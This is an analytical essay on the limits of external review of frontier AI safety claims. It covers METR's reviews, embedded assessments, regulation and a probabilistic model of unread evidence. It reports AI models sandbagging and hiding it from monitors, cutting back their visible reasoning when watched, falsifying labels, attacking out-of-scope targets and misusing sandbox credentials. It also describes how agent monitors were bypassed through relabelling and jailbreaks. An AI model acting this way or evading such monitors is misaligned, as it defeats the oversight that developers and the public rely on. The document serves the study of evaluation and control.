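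The lowest answer the survey offered was "below 50%". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, so even fifteen sincere answers could not establish that the risk was very low. Respondents could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that its purpose was to help rule a capability threshold in or out. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could only reduce the number of such answers, although METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

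Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. A better survey would not have fixed this argument. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically even if people still chose the direction of research and AI did the rest. Anthropic had also assumed, without an explicit argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

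METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Experience after release is good evidence about a model already in use, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release that model and will provide little evidence about a much stronger successor.

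Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report differed in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the internal report to work from and call their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the company's models as of 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues started work before that announcement and did not have such access.

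### What the Nimrod Review found

Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and one of their worst failures involved a document that was too long and received too little attention. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the crash.

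Everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the job was complete. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, signed the work off without reading BAE's reports. Having an outside reviewer made the case look sounder than it was.

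Haddon-Cave thought the problem went beyond one aircraft. Safety cases had become too long and obscure, and contractors often wrote them to satisfy a rule, with little input from the people who operated the equipment. He recommended short, plain documents, proportionate to the risk and written by the organisation that has to use them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because the term "safety case" encourages authors to prove what they already assume. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic chose the similar title "risk report" for a different reason. They were describing the existing level of risk and did not claim to have met a level set in advance.

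Some AI system cards run to more than 200 pages, which makes the comparison with Nimrod uncomfortable. The reviewers of DeepMind's case ask developers for still more, including a log of hazards, numerical risk targets, a plan linking each safety requirement to a test, and an estimate of the remaining risk. These would have answered many of their questions. However, the Nimrod programme also had a hazard log, and nobody acted on its open entries. A developer could provide this detail and still keep the argument short by publishing a brief version that names its weakest steps, with separate supporting documents for reviewers who want to check a step.

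### Language models as drafters and critics

Researchers have tried using language models to write safety cases and to look for flaws in them. Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write safety cases and compared them with existing reference cases. They judged the results moderately accurate and reasonable, and close in meaning to the reference cases. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues asked language models to look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) in the safety cases for two systems. The models found defeaters that people had already recorded and some plausible new ones.

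These studies are small, and they probably understate what current models can do because the models they tested are now old. The drafting result is also less encouraging than it sounds, because a test that scores a draft on its resemblance to an existing safety case would also give a high score to a document like the Nimrod one, which had all the expected sections. Finding defeaters is a more promising use, because a person can judge each suggested doubt separately, and a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes instead of weakening the argument.

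The DeepMind review suggests where such a critic would help most. Much of its first half was close reading, which found a main claim broader than the text beneath it, undefined terms, a label indicating examples where there were none, and cited papers that supported only weaker claims. A current model should be able to do much of this, and a person can confirm each finding against the page in minutes. A model could also suggest routes to harm, although a long list of weak ones would recreate the problem at OpenAI, where checking the AI's output became the bottleneck.

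Developers already use models to produce evidence that safety arguments depend on. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic scanned its training environments with a language model to see whether any rewarded power-seeking. The scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, which METR learned only by asking. Anthropic had people do a basic check that those environments looked no more worrying than the rest, which removed much of METR's concern. METR also wanted a slightly different prompt, and recommended using several different models for scans this important, with people verifying their judgements. Different models share many errors, so human verification is the more valuable part of that advice.

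An AI reviewer working only from Anthropic's text could not have made the most important findings in METR's reviews. The text did not mention the pressure on the model's reasoning during training, the failed scans or the missing survey answer. These came to light because somebody asked the company questions it had to answer. An AI reviewer might have suggested some of those questions, but a person with access would still have to get the answers and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

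## Time, staff and access for outside reviewers

Anthropic answered METR's questions because it had agreed to. Most outside reviewers have less to work with. How much they can learn depends on how many days they get with a model, how many qualified people are available, and what the developer lets them see.

### Days and people

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to NPR, the two organisations had agreed on five, and SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Kasten expects the shortage of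 time to get worse.

Two weeks is enough to run tests but rarely enough to investigate a surprising result. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking the results and writing a report. If those tests turn up something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as reading individual successes and failures closely. If the worry remains, full expert red-teaming can take several more weeks. SecureBio's four days would not have covered the checking and the report for the automated tests. Better tools have probably shortened the automated tier since then, but the later tiers depend on people.

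Few people can do this work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Despite their scarcity, evaluators have little bargaining power because a developer can release a model without them. An evaluator that refuses a four-day window may get none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

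### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have nearly the same access as employees and usually work on the developer's premises. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the policy research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that developers should start hosting such assessments now.

In one of two pilots, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitors checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) removed the label, so the activity bypassed the monitors. A bug also left agents' calls to sub-agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day of METR finding it. Simple jailbreaks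 (prompts that get a model to ignore its instructions) reliably fooled the monitors, even when a monitor had a warning about the attack.

Reviewers could not have found the relabelled activity or the missing sub-agent calls by reading flagged transcripts, because neither reached a monitor. METR thought the labelling flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The published account of the pilot does not mention any test of whether the monitors' flags reached a person quickly enough to matter.

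The other pilot, the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, covered the agents' behaviour in a single incident. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Charnock and colleagues set out a much wider range of evidence that evaluators could ask for.

| Source | What evaluators could see | Main costs to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Monitors, sandboxes, training environments, unreleased models | Exposes valuable methods; live tests can set off false alarms |
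| Staff | Interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings, internal messages | Takes staff time; employees may reveal too much or hold back |
| Documents | Test transcripts, logs of internal agents, incident reports, safety cases, board minutes, unredacted reports | Lawyers must check and redact; a court may order disclosure |

They want developers to grant requests for relevant information by default and to give evaluators a specific reason for any refusal. Evaluators can also check one source against another. For example, an evaluator who reads in a policy that staff review every serious flag can check the incident logs to see whether they did.

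Handing over documents is a lot of work for a developer, because legal and other staff have to find the relevant ones and remove personal data and anything outside the agreed scope. Unless software does the redacting, somebody has to read each transcript before deciding what to black out. The half hour an outside reviewer spends on each of the hypothetical developer's transcripts therefore requires at least another half hour from the developer's staff, or at least 1,500 hours for a sample of 3,000. Working on site avoids much of this, because evaluators can read the originals on company laptops. The developer then has to screen only what leaves the building, mainly the evaluators' notes and the final report.

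Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed public report at least quarterly. Developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that the findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date. After a serious incident or a major change, the evaluators would look more closely at the systems involved. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board.

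US regulators already keep staff on site in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and federal examiners have a continuous presence inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

The AI equivalent would need more than one person for each developer. The GovAI paper lists eight things to assess, from how much agent activity the monitors cover to whether today's alignment methods will still work on stronger models. METR covered most of two of them in three weeks. At that pace, one evaluator would need about twelve weeks for a full round at one company, nearly the whole quarter. The remaining items will probably take longer, because judging alignment methods takes expertise comparable to that of a developer's senior researchers.

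### Objections and replies

An evaluator who works in a developer's offices will overhear conversations, see systems outside the agreed scope and learn how its engineers approach problems, and redaction cannot remove that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can restrict evaluators' permissions, log their activity, keep them away from unrelated teams and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Some senior US bank examiners face a similar one-year ban on taking paid work from banks they have supervised. The paper argues that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival. This is persuasive for someone who assesses a single company, but less reassuring for a small organisation such as METR, which assesses several competing developers and whose staff could carry ideas between them without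 changing jobs.

Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a written finding can become evidence against the company. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. While assessments remain voluntary, only the developers that take part run this risk, so a conscientious company may end up worse off than one that refuses outside reviewers. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle court orders, letting developers correct factual errors and redact sensitive details, and perhaps letting them withdraw before publication. They also accept that developers will bear much of the risk, since assessments are partly meant to find improprieties. A right to withdraw would undermine that purpose, because the companies with the worst findings would have the most reason to use it. A law requiring every large developer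 to undergo assessment would address the unfairness better than a contract can.

Hosting evaluators also takes engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers away from other work, which may include safety work. According to the paper, much of the effort resembles taking on a new employee, and standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce it. Preventing incidents could also save money. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

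The strain on evaluators is more serious, because each person who moves into a developer's offices may have to give up pre-release testing or research. Charnock and colleagues hope that growing demand will expand the profession, but that growth will not come in time to help with next year's models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside reviewers employee-like access, but some of that access may already be shrinking. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are not providing all of it, because protecting their intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying.

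### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Signing is voluntary, and NPR describes outside evaluation in the EU as recommended rather than required.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models without the developer's consent, restrict the models' sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still needs qualified evaluators, and most of them work in the same small field.

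Illinois has gone further than any other US state with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start only in January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

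LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing their results. But a compliance audit is narrower than a safety review. Developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and use outside evaluators, and the auditor checks whether they have met the act's requirements. A company that followed a weak framework could pass. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps its own safety policy alongside it. An auditor may therefore check a document that is not the one guiding the company's decisions.

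### More models for the same reviewers

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A handful of models exceed that threshold today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would mean roughly 57 new ones a year between those years.

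At 20 business days per model, a team that specialises in one risk, such as biology, could test about 11 models a year. Five such teams could keep up with 57 models a year if the releases came at even intervals. Other teams would have to cover hacking, autonomy and alignment. If every model also came with a safety case, and reviewing each case took four person-months, as the outside review of DeepMind's did, the reviews would take 19 person-years annually. Many of the models will be closely related, which should shorten the work. A few dozen organisations could plausibly do all of this if they grew.

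Outside reviewers could not read the underlying evidence. If each of the 57 models came with as many transcripts as the hypothetical developer has, reading them would take about 1,600 person-years every year.

Officials will mostly see summaries of safety evidence. California's law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The developer writes the summary, and the office can't check it without access to the underlying evidence and staff who can interpret it.

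### Proposals to buy time

Slowing development would give the same reviewers more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment work. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a more advanced one.

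Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait, keeping a newly trained frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

How much evidence people can review during a waiting period depends on how many reviewers there are. For the hypothetical developer, showing that fewer than one transcript in 1,000 contains a problem takes about 2,150 hours of reading, if reviewers catch 70% of the problem transcripts they read. The table shows how many people would need to read eight hours every business day to finish before the wait ends.

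| Time available | Business days | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests of Astra | 4 | 67 |
| Anthropic's own wait (14 days) | 10 | 27 |
| AEF-1 standard | 20 | 13 |
| Proposed legal wait, shorter version (60 days) | 43 | 6 |
| Proposed legal wait, longer version (90 days) | 64 | 4 |

The longer waits would also suit reviews of safety arguments. METR's first three reviews of Anthropic's reports would all have fit within 90 days, and two within 60, but none within 14.

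However, the wait would restrict only one use of a model. Unless a separate testing rule prevented it, a developer could still release the model to the public on the tenth day, and evaluators such as SecureBio would be as rushed as before. Amodei's outline does include mandatory testing and would give the government power to block unsafe models.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, quotes his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small custom models that businesses use cannot support them. This is a reasonable objection to audits and risk reports, which may cost a small firm almost as much as a large one. Illinois addresses this problem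 with a revenue threshold for audits. Sacks's objection is weaker when applied to the wait, which would affect only much stronger models that few start-ups train.

Sacks objected in August that testing models before release would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices where drivers queue for licences (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). With so few reviewers, a queue could well form. A fixed wait avoids this because it ends on a known date, whether or not the reviewers have finished. But under Amodei's proposal a qualified agency could extend the wait (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026), and an agency with too few staff might do so often.

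A 90-day wait would also shrink the US lead over China, which Sacks put at six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. The wait would equal a third to a half of that lead, but the actual loss should be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. However, a developer that built several much stronger models a year would have to wait each time. Amodei proposes tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would protect the lead and leave room for more careful development.

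Sacks also told the leading developers in September that if their models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its voluntary period is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The shorter period probably reflects how much a company will give up while its rivals carry on. Critics on the other side think even the legal version is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, has proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control.

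### Who pays, who chooses and who redacts

More time and access will not help much if reviewers have reasons to go easy on the developer. In Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks accuses METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's disclosures support part of this. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it relies on access to their unreleased models and free use of their products, which it says encourages it to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports, which it would have had little reason to do if Anthropic controlled its conclusions.

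Some professional ties are unavoidable in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Commercial ties are easier to avoid. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators should at a minimum avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies, would provide embedded evaluators. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with the standard Charnock and colleagues propose.

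Illinois lets AI developers hire their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding. Paying evaluators from a common fund would make them less dependent on the developers they review, provided developers had no say in who received the money.

How evidence is chosen matters as much as how reviewers are paid. An embedded evaluator with access to all the transcripts can sample them at random instead of relying on those the developer picked. Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, would also make it harder for the developer to prepare a flattering selection. Charnock and colleagues think such visits would be costly to arrange, though, because evaluators need vetting and supervised access.

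Publication terms can also keep information from readers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and information about how they monitor their agents. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also have withdrawn without public notice, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR says that its need for good relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central.

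Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond an agreed description of the work. Amodei has proposed a stricter rule: a developer could remove only material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, and could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues would also have evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. A developer that interpreted "commercially sensitive" broadly could still remove most of what an evaluator learns about how the company trains its models.

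## What a safety claim is worth when much of its evidence is unread

When a developer reports that it looked for a problem and found none, the report is only as reassuring as the search was likely to succeed. A simple calculation puts numbers on this. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a developer's evidence contains some particular serious problem, which means odds of 1 to 9. A clean review multiplies those odds by 1 − d, where

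d = share of the evidence covered × scanner recall × chance that a person confirms a true flag

The product d is the chance that the review would have caught the problem. The review misses the problem if the scanner never processes the transcript, processes it without raising a flag, or raises a flag that a person then dismisses. The review comes back clean with probability 1 − d if the problem exists and with probability 1 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the factor is the first probability divided by the second.

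With full coverage, 90% recall and 80% confirmation, d is 0.72. The odds fall from 0.111 to 0.031, and the probability from 10% to about 3%. If the agent concealed the problem and the scanner's recall on concealed problems is 30%, d is 0.24 and the probability falls only to about 8%.

A reader rarely knows in advance which case applies. If the original 10% chance of a problem is split equally between open and concealed problems, a clean review lowers it to about 5.5%, and nearly three quarters of the remaining chance comes from concealed problems.

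### What the model assumes

The 10% starting figure is arbitrary, but the same multiplication works for any other. With 90% recall and 80% confirmation, a reader who starts at 50% ends at 22%, and one who starts at 1% ends at 0.3%. The model also assumes that people never confirm a false flag, and that they confirm concealed problems as often as open ones. The second assumption is optimistic. If people confirm only half of the flags on concealed problems, the 8% becomes 8.6%.

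The share of transcripts reviewed is the right measure of coverage only for a problem that appears in a single transcript. The invented developer has 100 bad transcripts among 100,000, so a random 1% sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time.

Recall in this model is best read as the chance that the scanner can recognise this kind of problem at all, because its misses across the 100 bad transcripts are not independent. A scanner that classifies using any password an agent finds as acceptable will pass all 100. If each transcript had an independent 72% chance of being caught, a clean review would be practically impossible when the problem existed, so getting one would almost prove that it did not.

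Finally, the model assumes that the problem left a trace in the evidence. A test that gives the AI no reason to misbehave produces clean transcripts whatever the AI is like. For claims about the AI rather than a set of transcripts, d needs a fourth factor, the chance that the test would bring out the behaviour.

### One monitor, very different recall

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports actual recall values. OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave in several ways, removed the instruction from the record, and measured how often an automated monitor detected the misbehavior. The table's last column applies the discounting model to a reader who starts at 10%, assuming full coverage and 80% confirmation.

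| What OpenAI told Astra to do | What the monitor read | Recall | 10% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted server | Reasoning and actions | 100% | 2.2% |
| Write worse code than it could | Reasoning and actions | Below 50% | Over 6% |
| Answer questions on dangerous topics badly, and hide it | Reasoning only | Below 11% | Over 9% |
| Write worse code than it could, and hide it | Reasoning and actions | 2.1% | 9.8% |

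As in METR's tests, the monitors caught open rule-breaking more often than deliberate underperformance. On the dangerous-topics test, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol lowered its score by the same amount, but its written reasoning revealed the underperformance nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

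These results mean that a clean scan for hidden underperformance should barely change anyone's mind. They don't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative, because the model was following instructions.

### The sandbagging check on Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a check for sandbagging on its dangerous-capability tests, where a low score can mean that a model gets no extra safeguards. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and signs that the model was considering any of these, and separately for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses when the sandbagging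 score was above zero or the concern score was at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found "no instances of explicit sandbagging".

A sample of 1,000 transcripts is large enough to detect frequent sandbagging. If more than 0.3% of the transcripts had contained it, the sample would very probably have included a case. But the sample covers four versions of the model, and Anthropic did not publish the split. If the split was even, only 250 transcripts came from the released model, and the upper bound for that model rises to 1.2%. Where Anthropic had run a test on the helpful-only version, it sampled only from that version, so for those tests the check includes no transcripts from the released model. *Sandbagging*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic gave the split when it repeated the exercise, with 403 transcripts from the final model, all on non-biological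 tasks, and 597 from a helpful-only variant on biological tasks.

The word "explicit" limits the claim more than the sample does. METR's best monitor caught 78% of sandbagging that was often obvious. With that recall and an 80% chance that the researcher confirms a correct flag, a reader who thought sandbagging was 10% likely would lower that estimate to about 4%. OpenAI's recall on Astra's hidden underperformance was below 11%, and at 11% the estimate would fall only to about 9%. Anthropic published neither the grader's error rates nor the number of flags. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because the researcher reviewed the grader's responses, and a grader's explanation can be confidently wrong.

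Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging the model never mentions "could easily go undetected", and ran a second check that did not depend on reading. A model that began to sandbag partway through training should show falling scores. Anthropic compared successive snapshots on about 200 tasks and found eight with a clear drop. It could explain six, for example by refusals or by scores already close to the maximum. It had no clear explanation for the other two, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. This check would miss a model that had sandbagged from the start.

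Comparing scores across subjects could fill some of the gap. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argues that the best defence against sandbagging is that abilities tend to rise together, so dangerous-biology scores that lag behind harmless biology scores should prompt questions. In November Mowshowitz applied this reasoning to GPT-6.2 Astra. One outside group found large improvements in its biology skills, another found both gains and losses, and two experts rated it weak at thinking up threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back. Differences between the tests could produce the same pattern, so the results are a reason to test further but don't yet show sandbagging.

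### What the testers concluded about GPT-6 Astra

The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours (2026) said on its podcast that testers could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. The system card supports a narrower claim. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version for three days and could see its written reasoning at high volume for two of them. In one of Apollo's six test environments, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

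Astra's reasoning also showed that it suspected a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". That judgment covers only Apollo's own results. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra and reported definite findings.

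Reading the transcripts more carefully would not have solved Apollo's problem, because a misaligned model that recognises a test and behaves well leaves the same transcripts as an aligned one. The difficulty therefore lies in the fourth factor. If a misaligned Astra would have shown itself in half of such tests, then with 90% recall and 80% confirmation the 10% probability of misalignment falls to 6.6%. If it would have behaved well in every test, the probability stays at 10% after any number of runs.

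The same thing had happened in February with Opus 4.6. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo reported no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but so much evaluation awareness that it expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

80,000 Hours overstated what the testers said, but it was right that an important outside test gave the safety claim little support. OpenAI based its confidence on other evidence, mainly its own alignment tests and a simulation of its employees' coding work.

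### Claims that survive partial reading

A reader can trust some claims even when most of the evidence is unread. Once a reviewer confirms one case of a problem, the unread transcripts can only add more cases. In simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, or at least 55 times.

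It can still be unclear what the cases mean. The institute said its results would be notably weaker evidence about real attacks if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are simulated. It also said that models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

Scores are also fairly reliable, because a few misread transcripts change them only a little. After publishing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found three more cases in a test of expert-level questions, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Three more cases in a web-research test lowered that score by about a quarter of a percentage point. If Anthropic had claimed that the model never cheated on these tests, any one of the six cases would have disproved the claim.

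Unread evidence most weakens claims that nothing happened. For the same card, Anthropic re-ran 9,000 random staff requests to its coding agent and reported that "there was no sabotage flagged". This wording is careful because it describes the flags, not the behaviour. With a perfect scanner, 9,000 clean runs would put the rate of sabotage at no more than about 1 run in 3,000. If the scanner catches only 30% of sabotage and 80% of those catches are confirmed, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 700.

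Claims that a model has not crossed a threshold have the same weakness. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that using the model does not double the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz points to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 repeated fits, 32 gave a value of 2 or more. Because the interval extends above 2, the estimate does not show that the true value is below the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate of roughly 1.9 was for a somewhat stronger internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

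### Is measured AI review good enough?

People disagree about how to respond to evidence they cannot read, largely over which factor in the model anyone can improve. Optimists think AI review is good enough if developers measure its errors. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, thinks researchers can build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people trust more than themselves.

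Measurement has already proved useful. OpenAI tested its monitors, found that they miss hidden underperformance, and published the result. When measured recall for a planted-server attack is 100%, there is good reason to believe a clean scan for that attack.

A monitor's measured recall may not hold once a model has a reason to hide its behavior. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and in some successful attacks wrote none. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less of its cheating on coding tasks. A developer could therefore measure good recall on a model that behaves normally and then rely on that figure for a model that is hiding its behavior.

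### Can AI review its peers?

Others think AI systems can't be trusted to judge one another. Greenblatt told Transformer that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that score well, discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, said that models are better at producing things that sound right than things that are right. If such models help build their successors, the successors may inherit their blind spots.

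Mowshowitz raises the separate worry of collusion, asking how anyone can trust the results if Claude is always evaluating Claude. Anthropic tested for this by labelling transcripts as the work of Claude or of another model, and found only a small bias in favour of Claude. Mowshowitz replies that the labels would make no difference to a model that recognised its own style. So far there is much stronger evidence for shared mistakes than for collusion.

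Using another company's tests or models reduces the risk of favouritism but does less to address shared mistakes. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results.

Refusing AI help altogether is worse. If people with 70% recall read 200 of the invented developer's transcripts, they have a 13% chance of finding any of the 100 problems, and a clean result lowers the probability that a problem exists only from 10% to 8.8%. If they read 3,000, which takes 1,500 hours, their chance of finding one is 88%, and a clean result lowers the probability to 1.3%. This is better than a complete scan with 30% recall for a concealed problem that occurs 100 times, provided people recognise the problem when they see it. If only one transcript is bad, a clean result from the same 1,500 hours lowers the probability only to 9.8%. Distrust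 of AI reviewers is therefore a good reason to add a random human sample to the scan, but a poor reason to drop the scan.

### Would slowing down help?

A slower pace would give people time to read more, but coverage is not the main constraint on finding concealed problems. With full coverage and 30% recall, a review that finds nothing lowers the probability of a concealed problem only from 10% to 8%, however long the review takes. Extra time helps with these problems only if researchers use it to build better detectors and more convincing tests.

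David Robinson, who led the writing of the Astra card, resigned from OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that before building much more capable systems, developers need "new science" to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Robinson calls alignment a science problem rather than an engineering one, because nobody yet knows how to solve it. If that is right, reviewers might be no better at finding hidden misbehaviour at the end of a fixed waiting period than at the start.

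80,000 Hours compares two ways to slow AI development, one of which is a system of checkpoints. A model that reaches a dangerous level of skill cannot advance until its developer shows that it can keep the model under control, so the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem does. But a checkpoint is only as good as its tests, and by the time it applies, the dangerous model already exists and hackers could steal it.

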